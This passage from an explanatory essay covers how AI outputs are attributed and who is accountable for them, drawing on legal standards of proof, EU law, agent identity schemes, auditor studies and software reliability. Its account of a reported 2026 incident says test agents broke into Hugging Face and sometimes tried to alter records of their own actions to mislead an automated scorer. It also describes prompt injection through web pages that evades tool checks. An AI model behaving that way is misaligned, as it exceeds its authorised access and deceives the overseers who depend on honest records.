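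The finding is sensitive for some providers but not for others. The test rarely flags most honest services, so an ordinary provider would probably have passed if it had been honest. The service that adds its own system prompt would have failed 99 per cent of long-answer audits even if it had been honest, so for that provider the fingerprint is no more sensitive than market-share evidence. Enoch and colleagues regard DNA evidence as sensitive because investigators would probably not have found an innocent person's DNA at the scene. A fingerprint test resembles DNA evidence in this respect only if the auditor has ruled out honest set-ups that produce the same result.

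The hospital might instead have the record of the overdose request and find that the promised model fails to reproduce the answer when the request is replayed. This is evidence about the disputed event itself. The replay would probably have passed if the promised model had written the answer, so the failure suggests that another model wrote it. The other main explanations are a difference in hardware or software, a wrong random seed and a damaged record, which an investigator can check by repeating the replay on the provider's own set-up. Even so, the failure would show only that the promised model didn't write the answer, and the patient would still have to show that the switch caused the harm.

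Even the fingerprint calculation uses a statistic about the market. Two flags make cheating 92 per cent likely only if one provider in ten cheats, so a court that refuses to judge a provider by its competitors' behaviour can't simply adopt that figure. An expert could instead report that a flag is ten times as likely from a cheat as from an honest provider and leave the starting probability to the court. Such likelihood ratios are now a common measure of the relevance of evidence at trial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. The court would still need a starting probability, but it could see which part of the conclusion comes from the test.

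### How sure a court must be

Courts don't wait for philosophers to agree before they decide cases. They use different standards of proof for different proceedings, partly because some mistakes are worse than others. Let *M* be the harm of wrongly holding an innocent party liable and *O* the harm of wrongly letting a guilty one off. If the probability of guilt is *P*, holding the party liable has an expected harm of (1 − *P*)*M*, and letting it off has an expected harm of *PO*. Liability is the less harmful choice when

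*P* > *M*/(*M* + *O*).

If wrongly punishing a party is as bad as wrongly letting one off, punishment is justified when the probability that the party is responsible exceeds 50 per cent. The threshold rises to 90 per cent if wrongful punishment is nine times as bad, and to 95 per cent if it is 19 times as bad.

| Proceeding | Standard | Usual numerical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for damages in England or the United States | More likely than not | Above 50% |
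| Some serious civil allegations in the United States, such as fraud | Clear and convincing evidence | No agreed figure, but between the civil and criminal standards |
| Claim for damages in Germany | The judge must be personally convinced | None |
| Criminal prosecution in England or the United States | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Often 90% or 95% |

Courts often resist interpreting standards of proof as numbers. Thomson cites a 1969 survey in which almost a third of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with complete certainty, while more than two thirds chose 95 per cent or less.

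On the numerical reading, a single flag at 53 per cent just meets the ordinary civil standard. It would fail if cheating were slightly less common than the assumed one in ten, so the provider's lawyers would focus on that assumption. Two independent flags, which together give 92 per cent, would comfortably meet the civil standard but not a criminal threshold of 95 per cent. The hospital and the provider could avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance, in their contract, that two failed audits reduce the price, because nobody would then have to decide whether the provider cheated.

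### Paying by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a claim proceed even though the plaintiff couldn't identify which company had caused the harm. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell blamed it for the tumour she developed as an adult. About 200 companies had made DES, and the court held that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made her mother's pills.

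Suppose Red Cab causes six taxi accidents and Green Cab causes four, each costing $100,000. If courts always hold the likelier company fully liable, Red Cab pays the whole $1 million and Green Cab pays nothing. Under this rule, courts divide each loss by market share, so Red Cab pays $600,000 and Green Cab pays $400,000, which matches the damage each caused.

*Sindell* would be a poor precedent for blaming a provider on the ground that most of its competitors cheat. All the companies in that case had made the drug that Sindell said was dangerous, so the main uncertainty was which of them had harmed her. In Mrs Smith's case, as Thomson points out, Red Cab may have done nothing wrong. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* compares the blue bus case with that of a company that has illegally emitted a toxic fume for over twenty years, where the wrongdoing is also not in doubt. The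 hospital could make an argument like Sindell's if three resellers had all used the same cheap model and nobody knew which had supplied the overdose answer. A court might then divide the damages in proportion to the number of answers each had supplied.

*Sindell* is also a counterexample to Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that the law has consistently rejected partial allocation. They use this claim to defend their Accountability Horizon theorem's requirement that shares of responsibility add up to the whole. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California court clarified that each DES maker owes only its own share. If the companies a plaintiff sues made 80 per cent of the DES and her damages are $1 million, she receives $800,000 and nobody pays the rest. The court knew that its rule would leave some of the loss unassigned.

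Tibebu and Shemtaga base another of their axioms partly on the literature on proportional causation, which holds that liability should scale with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Under that principle, if there is only one suspect and the probability that it caused the harm is 53 per cent, the victim bears 47 per cent of the loss.

Lawmakers often dislike dividing liability by each party's share of the risk or the market. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), Britain's highest court divided liability for an asbestos disease among employers according to the risk each had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year, so that a victim could recover full damages from any one responsible employer. Several American states have refused to adopt market-share liability. Gifford (2006) describes American courts as inconsistent in letting victims of mass-market products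 recover without proof of individual causation, and objects that doing so turns this part of the law into something like a social welfare programme.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier for victims to prove a claim when the evidence is uncertain, but it does not apportion damages by probability. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

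Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, personal injury and damage to some private property. The patient could therefore bring a claim, but the hospital couldn't use the Directive to recover what it paid for answers from the wrong model.

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The Directive helps with this in several ways:

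- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
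- Once there is a proven defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Rebuttal would also work in the stadium case, where the ten honest spectators could escape liability by showing their tickets. A provider with a good record of the overdose request could defend itself in a similar way, but an honest provider that kept no record might lose.

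A single flag from a fingerprint test would probably help the patient more in obtaining disclosure than in proving the case at trial. The patient may not need to prove which model answered. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and advice to take ten times the safe dose could make it defective whichever model wrote the advice. Substituting a cheaper model doesn't by itself make the product defective if that model is just as safe. The provider might argue that the patient's complaint is about information, which the Directive's recitals distinguish from software and exclude from product liability. Courts will have to decide whether dosing advice that a model generates for one pharmacist is more like a fault in a program or a mistake in a textbook.

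## From the model to the people responsible for it

Even conclusive proof of which model wrote the overdose advice would not be enough to identify whom the patient should sue, because many people can use the same model and several firms can be involved in producing one answer.

### One model, many possible parties

A developer trains a model, a provider runs it, a deployer builds it into a product or workflow, and a user sends the request. One firm may fill all four roles, or they may be split among firms in different countries. A fingerprint match narrows the search only to those with access to the model. For a popular hosted model, that could be millions of customers, and for an openly released one, it is anyone with a suitable computer.

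The provider's records can usually connect a request to an account, but the account holder may not have made the request, because people share and steal logins. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents stored files in an account that belonged to a customer of another company. An investigator who relied on the name on that account would have accused someone who wasn't involved.

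Agents add a further difficulty because an operator can start thousands of copies of the same agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an agent identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent behaves, a cryptographic key and a delegation from a responsible person. Identical copies share a fingerprint and may share a behavior record. The key distinguishes the copies, but only the delegation leads to someone who can answer for the agent. The delegation also limits what the agent may do and for how long, so it can help show whether the agent exceeded its authority.

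Pictures and videos raise the same problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an investigator may be able to attribute a picture to a particular model even when its use was unauthorised. From the file alone, an investigator can estimate whether a picture is synthetic, but usually can't establish who made it or whether they had permission.

If a hospital's contract makes the provider responsible for every reply the provider sends, the hospital has to prove only that a reply came from the provider, not which model wrote it.

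### Following a dose through four agents

Suppose the hospital automates its prescription checks, and an order passes through four agents.

1. The hospital's intake agent sends the patient's weight and the name of the drug.
2. A contractor's dosing agent replies "50 mg", although the right dose is 5 mg.
3. A software company's agent turns the reply into an order.
4. The hospital's records agent enters the order in the patient's chart, and a nurse gives the dose.

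If every agent signs its messages and the recipients keep them, an investigator can work backwards from the chart. The chart matches the order, and the order matches the dosing agent's reply. The intake agent's message was correct, so the error entered at the dosing agent, which signed its reply with the contractor's key.

The signature doesn't show which model produced the number. Zhou points out that signatures and tamper-evident logs establish who sent what to whom, but that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run an undeclared model and sign the result. A signature also identifies the key's registered owner, who may not be the person using the key.

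In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) test a design that closes some of these gaps. The organisation receiving a request checks who issued the sender's certificate, then compares the sender's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions. In a simulated federation, signature checks alone stopped 56 per cent of attacks that used a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, while checking the issuer stopped all of them. Identity checks stopped no model substitutions, but comparing the model with the approved version stopped every one.

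Nguyen and Husain argue that a stolen certificate is useless without its private key, but they did not measure this. A thief who also had the key could sign as the real owner. Their simulation compared models only when a request first entered the federation and did not check agents further along the chain. In the hospital's case, such a system could approve the intake agent without examining the dosing agent.

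### What one unverifiable agent does to a chain

Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem applies to a chain that starts with a trusted person or organisation and continues through a series of agents, each of which works on the output of the one before. Under the theorem, if nobody can verify the computation of one agent before the last, nobody can verify that any later agent's output comes from a legitimate chain going back to the source, even if every later agent passes its own checks.

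The proof has three steps.

1. Agent *k* may have run an undeclared model, so its output may differ from what the declared model would have written.
2. The next agent takes that output as its input. Replaying the next agent shows at most that it processed this input correctly, not that the input was right.
3. The same reasoning applies to each agent after that.

In the hospital's chain, the software company could prove that its agent faithfully turned "50 mg" into an order, but the dose would still come from a dosing agent that nobody could check.

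The theorem follows almost directly from Zhou's definition of verification, but it is a useful warning to anyone who plans to check only the last agent. Zhou's measure of how far verification extends has a small flaw, because it gives the same score to a chain whose last agent is unverifiable as to one in which every agent is verifiable.

Later outputs may still be correct, and someone can still be held to account for them, even though one agent can't be verified. The signed messages show that "50 mg" came from the contractor, so the hospital knows whom to question, although the unverifiable agent limits what anyone can prove about the computation. If the other three agents pass replay, the fourth becomes more suspect, and a contract can penalise the contractor for keeping no record that others can check.

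Zhou recommends a checkpoint after any agent that nobody can verify, such as a human review, attested hardware or a second run. A pharmacist who compared "50 mg" with a reference book would stop the error without learning which model made it. Zhou also suggests using models with reproducible outputs in the middle of a chain. Repeated outputs from Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, where 1 means identical text, while those from Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169.

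If each agent is checked only by sampling, the uncertainty adds up across the chain. After 500 replays without a failure, the upper limit on one agent's rate of undetected failures is about 0.9 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. With four agents, up to 3.7 per cent of requests could involve a failure somewhere in the chain, and confidence that all four limits hold could be as low as 96 per cent.

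### Auditors that repeat what they read

Investigators often have only the reports that each organisation chooses to file, not the full messages. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tests whether an AI auditor that reads such reports can find where a fault began. The experiment simulated a supply chain of six companies, from raw materials to a shop, with one agent at each. Arslan inserted a defect, such as a missing document or an inconsistent quantity, at one of the first five companies and kept a matching set of cases with no defect. Each agent could see only what its company would see, and then filed a report that could name the step where it thought the fault began.

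The study tested whether telling agents that they share responsibility makes them report fewer problems as the chain grows longer, and found no such effect. The more important results come from the audits, many of which Arslan labels exploratory.

The auditor mostly passed on the agents' claims. It made no accusations in 7,996 clean cases in which no agent had raised an alarm. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34 per cent of cases for chains of GPT-4.1 mini agents and 63 per cent for chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. In 95 per cent of cases with a real defect, it chose a step that some agent had already suggested.

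Arslan then deleted the clause that stated the suspected origin and left the rest of each report unchanged. In the table, the agents count as wrong if none of them named the true origin.

| Agents in the chain | Their suggestion | Auditor correct with the clause | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
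| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

With wrong suggestions, the auditor did much worse than random guessing among the five possible steps, which would be right 20 per cent of the time. When the same auditor read the original documents instead, it found the true origin in 60 per cent of the GPT-4.1 mini cases in the first row, so the failure came largely from the reports.

Whether deleting the clause helps depends on how often the agents are wrong. For the GPT-4.1 mini chains, deletion raises the auditor's accuracy by 41.2 percentage points when the agents are wrong and lowers it by 14.7 points when they are right, so it breaks even when they are wrong about 26 per cent of the time (14.7/(41.2 + 14.7)). The Claude agents were wrong in about 27 per cent of cases, close to their break-even point of 25 per cent, and deleting the clause hardly changed the auditor's overall accuracy.

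The harm also appeared with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, and in a simulated software supply chain, where deleting the clause had no clear downside. All the cases were synthetic, and newer models may be better auditors, but greater capability did not guarantee independence. Without the clause, GPT-5 found the true origin less often than the cheaper auditor did in the GPT-4.1 mini cases where the agents were wrong.

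The auditor's instructions also affected its findings. An early version included the statement that somebody had introduced a defect, and the auditor wrongly accepted this in 62 and 83 per cent of clean cases where every agent had been silent. A hospital that asks an auditor which supplier caused the overdose may get a name because the question implies that a supplier did. It would do better to give the auditor the original messages, ask whether there was a fault, and withhold the suppliers' theories until the auditor has reached a view.

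### An identity that two agencies must reveal

In the hospital's chain, the contractor is a known company, but an agent run by a stranger needs some other link to a person. Some proposals would make every operator identify itself to every service it uses, which would give many businesses information they could misuse. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe hides the operator's identity from businesses but lets a legal authority find it out. This provides the link to a definite person that He and colleagues think accountability requires.

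The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity once and gives the State Information Center a reference number instead of the person's name. The Center links that number to the agent's public key. Businesses see only a credential showing that the agent belongs to a verified person or organisation, not the name or the number. They keep a record of each credential they check.

To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then compels the Ministry to say whose it is. Only the legal authority learns both which number belongs to the agent and whose number it is, an arrangement that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding. Organisations go through a separate business register because their identities are largely public.

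The separation is institutional, so a government that can compel both bodies can identify anyone in the system, and no cryptographic control would stop an improper request. He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme, in which several independent keyholders must cooperate before anyone learns the name, would resist abuse better. It would also be harder to run, and the state would probably still appoint the keyholders.

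Even without running a trace, the Center can link all of one person's agents into a profile under the same reference number. He and colleagues conclude that people who mainly fear exploitation by companies may prefer a system like this, while those who mainly fear the state should hold their own credentials. They advise against such a system where courts can't restrain the tracing authority. They expect it not to work across borders, because a country with strong legal protections should not honour tracing requests made without them.

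### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI

No such register led investigators to OpenAI. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the main attack, which took place between 11 and 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company said it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards had been defeated or an unrestricted open one.

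OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July an internal alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity during a test of its models' cyber capabilities, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

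OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents about a week after it ended and four days after the victim's announcement. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI later acknowledged early signals that could have prompted a faster response. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, unnamed people familiar with the investigation say that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had received an alert.

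The strongest evidence was the match between records that two companies had kept separately. A fingerprint would have been little help to Hugging Face, because the main model involved was an unreleased research model that no outsider could have included in a candidate set. The intrusion also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI later released that model to the public, so a match to it would have left many other possible operators.

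Hugging Face could tell which company was responsible for explaining the attack without knowing each model's share of it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that the unreleased model had been the main one.

In response, OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also invited the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine about 1,300 agent transcripts. Their 91-page analysis gave outsiders far more evidence than OpenAI's word alone, although OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July.

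Another case took longer to discover. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June but that it did not learn of this until August. By then, an organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no records left to compare.

### Records that European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Other articles require developers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, long enough to have covered the gap between June and August in the Medicare case.

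These duties do not apply yet. A law amending the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to a prescription checker that counts as a medical device.

Article 12 also leaves open much of what the logs must contain. It lists specific entries, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A hospital's AI system could therefore comply without recording a commitment to the model's weights for each answer. The hospital would have to ask for that record in its contract.

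Article 50 requires developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a form that machines can read and detect. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems on the market before then have until 2 December 2026. The exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. A voluntary code of practice is meant to show how to comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined signed metadata with invisible watermarks and added logging or fingerprinting where those fell short.

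To meet this duty, a mark has to show that content is artificial, but not which model made it or who asked for it. Marks can also be lost. Jia and colleagues define a mark's durability as its chance of surviving the changes a file is likely to undergo. If a mark has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each repost, and the reposts are independent, only 59 per cent of marks will survive five of them. Printing the hospital's dosing advice would remove its metadata.

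### Records, statistics and privacy

Good records can replace statistical attribution for identifying who sent something. The signatures in the hospital's chain lead to the contractor, and matching logs led Hugging Face and OpenAI to the same conclusion about the sender. Fingerprinting would have been slower and less certain in both cases.

Records are less reliable about which model ran, because the party under suspicion usually writes them. A signed log entry that names the promised model proves only that the provider claimed to have run it. An auditor who copies the entry into a report makes the same mistake as Arslan's auditor. Fingerprints and sampled replay can still independently check the log, and fingerprints may be the only evidence when someone has kept no records or destroyed them.

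The agent must also be unable to alter the log. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to alter accounts of their own actions to mislead an automated scorer. OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

Every additional record can leak. A full log of the pharmacists' questions would reveal patients' illnesses and medicines and the staff's working habits. Zhou's proposed ledger reduces this risk by storing commitments instead of text. An agent can also prove that it has a valid certificate without revealing everything in it. Checking such a proof took 13.8 milliseconds in Zhou's tests, about 142 times as long as an ordinary check but still brief.

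A commitment is useful in a dispute only if somebody has kept the original text. The hospital is the natural choice to keep it, because it already holds the patient's records under a duty of confidentiality. The provider could keep the commitment, the random seed and its record of the computation, and see the question again only if someone challenged the answer. The commitment should include a random number, since otherwise anyone who obtained the commitment could try every likely drug and dose until one matched.

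## Why safety-critical use asks for more

The hospital's signed messages and commitments may establish who is accountable for the overdose after a nurse has given it, but they don't prevent it, just as a flight recorder can help investigators work out why an aircraft crashed but can't stop the crash.

A use is safety-critical if a single failure can cause death or similarly grave, irreversible harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a higher threshold for large aircraft. In its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a function is safety-critical if its failure would be catastrophic, which usually means at least two deaths. On that scale, a single fatal overdose would be classed only as "hazardous".

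People who depend on such a system need somebody to take responsibility after harm, but they also need the harm prevented, and evidence that meets one need may not meet the other. In Zhou's framework, software compares an agent's tools with the list in its certificate and refuses access if they differ, which can prevent harm. But if an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads, the agent's tools stay the same and it passes the check. Zhou's log can show where those instructions entered, but only afterwards. Conversely, a pump that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum could have protected the patient without revealing anything about which model wrote the advice.

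Even proof that the promised model wrote every answer would rule out only substitution, not bad advice.

### How many clean checks a low rate takes

If 500 checks find no failures, we can say with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.9 per cent, which still allows roughly 9,000 failures in a million requests. For small rates, the number of failure-free checks needed is about 4.6 divided by the rate to be ruled out, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many checks.

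| Limit on the failure rate, at 99% confidence | Clean checks needed | Time the hospital takes to receive that many answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 500 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 17 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 4.6 years |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 46 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 46,000 years |

A provider that answers a billion requests a day could run 4.6 million checks on less than half a per cent of one day's traffic. A limit of one in a million is therefore feasible for a large service as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about one hospital, whose requests may differ from those of other users.

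The table's figures also hold only if every check detects any violation present. At the lowest detection rates that Guo and colleagues measured, the one-in-a-million limit would require about 11 million clean checks for a smaller substitute model and about 350 million for an 8-bit version. Even if only one honest answer in 100,000 were falsely flagged, 4.6 million checks would produce about 46 false flags, and somebody would have to investigate and clear each one.

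Safety standards often require rates this low or lower. The FAA's guidance sets limits on failure rates per flight hour according to how bad the failure would be. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, has four integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table of the failure-free experience that would support each level. In the table below, the IEC figures are for the stricter end of level 4, and the aviation figures are calculated the same way.

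| Requirement | Highest failure rate | Failure-free experience for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, major failure | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 460,000 hours, or 53 years |
| Aircraft, hazardous failure | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 46 million hours, or 5,300 years |
| Aircraft, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion flight hours | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |
| IEC 61508 level 4, system in continuous use | 1 in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |
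| IEC 61508 level 4, system used only on demand | 1 in 100,000 demands | 460,000 demands |

The limit of one failure in a billion hours follows from a fairly modest goal. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from one accident caused by the aircraft's systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each can occur only a hundredth as often, or once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

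A failure limit per hour is also stricter than the same limit per request if the system handles many requests an hour. A flight-control program that reads its instruments ten times a second gets 360,000 inputs on a ten-hour flight. To keep its chance of failing during that flight to one in a billion, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion.

### What testing can't establish

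In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a program. If it just met the requirement for a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

Engineers normally repair faults as they find them, and Butler and Finelli tried to predict a program's final reliability from its rate of improvement. They used data on a real program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running. The later bugs take longer to find because common faults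 show up early and only rare ones remain.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is about 32 years for a system with one input an hour and about 16 months for a system with one input a day. They set this case aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow, but it matters for AI. If a model makes one grave decision a day, engineers could test it on thousands of simulated decisions overnight. Someone would still have to judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

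Littlewood and Strigini argue that if an observer had no earlier reason to trust a system, and it has run for some time without failing, there is only a 50 per cent chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore be almost convinced that the system is reliable enough before the test begins. A developer's good record doesn't add enough confidence, because even if a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, similar reasoning gives a one in 12 chance that the next won't be reliable enough.

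Daniels and Tudor think that even this relies too much on statistics. Suppose a program can't handle 29 February, and its owner starts it on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failing. The usual formula would put its failure rate at no more than about one in 7,600 hours, with 99 per cent confidence, but it is certain to fail the next day. The test missed the fault because it never included a 29 February. An audit with no questions about patients on many medicines has the same flaw.

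They also point out that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can show that the change makes no difference. If the provider updates its system every month, the hospital receives only about 8,300 answers from each version. An auditor who checked all of them and found no failures could still show only that the failure rate for that version's future answers is below about one in 1,800.

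### Where partial guarantees fall short

Suppose the hospital lets a model control its infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins, and the model adjusts them 1,000 times an hour. After 500 clean checks, a different model could still be making about nine of those adjustments an hour. If one of them kills a patient, the other 999 being correct doesn't undo the harm. A limit on the rate suits harms that accumulate slowly and can be put right, such as overcharging.

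Harm may also occur before anyone detects the violation. Too much of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing within minutes, so an auditor who reviews the previous day's records each morning could find every error and still be too late. Guo and colleagues' audits begin only after the answer arrives, which is soon enough to penalise a provider for overcharging but too late to stop a pump from delivering an overdose.

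Dangerous errors may be concentrated in rare cases. If one adjustment in 10,000 concerns a newborn, 500 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including no newborns. Engineers can often expose a weak bridge by loading it more heavily than traffic will, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that this seldom works for software, because software failures come from specific and unobvious combinations of events. Someone may also choose the rare case deliberately. Guo and colleagues' guarantee excludes attackers willing to use extra computing power to serve a different model, so it doesn't cover someone who would do that to harm one patient.

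Penalties can't always make up for the limits of partial guarantees. A provider with $50 million in assets can't pay for a city-wide blackout that costs billions, and no payment can bring back someone who has died.

Checks may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the hospital uses two tests, each of which misses one wrong model in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both tests would miss only one wrong model in a million. But if the second test also misses a tenth of the cases that the first one misses, both will miss one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. This could easily happen if both tests relied on the same faulty reference copy.

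The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe. Programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes failure by another more likely even if the programmers never spoke to each other. It is therefore a mistake to multiply the versions' failure rates as if the failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that using several versions increases reliability somewhat.

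Testing may not reveal the dependence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, joint failures would be too rare for anyone to expect to see one, but two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred-year test would probably record no joint failures and seem to confirm independence, although the system was hundreds of times less reliable than its makers believed.

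False alarms can be as dangerous as missed violations. If a test wrongly flags one honest adjustment in 100,000 and stops the pump each time, the hospital's pumps will stop about 88 times a year for no reason. Some of the patients affected may depend on a drug that keeps their heart beating. An unnecessary emergency shutdown is expensive but safe in most nuclear reactors, whereas a pilot can't switch off the flight controls and wait for an engineer. So under the FAA's guidance, both a malfunction and a loss of function count as failures. An alarm threshold that works for issuing fines could therefore be far too sensitive for a pump, but a less sensitive one would let more wrong adjustments through.

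### Why sampling works for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the best reason to doubt that grave risks always require complete evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors don't measure every container at every visit, even though missing a diversion could contribute to the destruction of a city.

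Inspectors can rely on samples because the agency has decided how much missing material matters and how soon it needs to detect the loss. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The *timeliness goal* reflects how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. It is traditionally one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to process, three months for the same materials in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors then choose a *detection probability*, traditionally 90 per cent in the most demanding cases, and calculate how many items to check.

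Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To get 8 kg, a thief has to empty at least four. If inspectors check 87 cans at random, the chance that they miss all four is

(113/200) × (112/199) × (111/198) × (110/197) ≈ 0.10,

so they have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. The thief could instead take 200 g from each of 40 cans. The sample would almost certainly include some of those, but a rough measurement might not notice the loss, so inspectors also measure some cans more precisely.

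If 2 kg were enough for a bomb, inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 cans to have the same probability of detection. The hospital has the same problem because one wrong answer can kill. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single wrong answer among the year's 100,000 answers, an auditor would have to check 90,000.

Detection has to come before the harm. The IAEA says that through early detection it "can alert the world to potential nuclear proliferation", which gives governments a chance to act before a bomb exists. False alarms also cause relatively little disruption. If a can seems too light, inspectors can weigh it again while the power station keeps running.

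Arms-control negotiators accepted similar reasoning. The Carter administration defended the 1979 SALT II treaty, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, by arguing that its verification was "adequate", meaning that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to threaten its security. Each side could have more than 2,000 missile launchers and bombers, so a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the military balance. Certainty would also have required inspections that neither government was likely to allow. If a treaty left each side only 20 launchers, ten hidden ones would matter a great deal, and the same verification would no longer be adequate.

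The safeguards system has failed when these conditions didn't hold. Some critics consider 8 kg too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Pure metal could also become bomb parts in about ten days, well within the one-month goal.

Sampling also reveals little about places that inspectors don't visit. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and wider access. The agency's conclusions still depend on what each country has agreed to. For India, Israel and Pakistan in 2024, it concluded only that the items under safeguards had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

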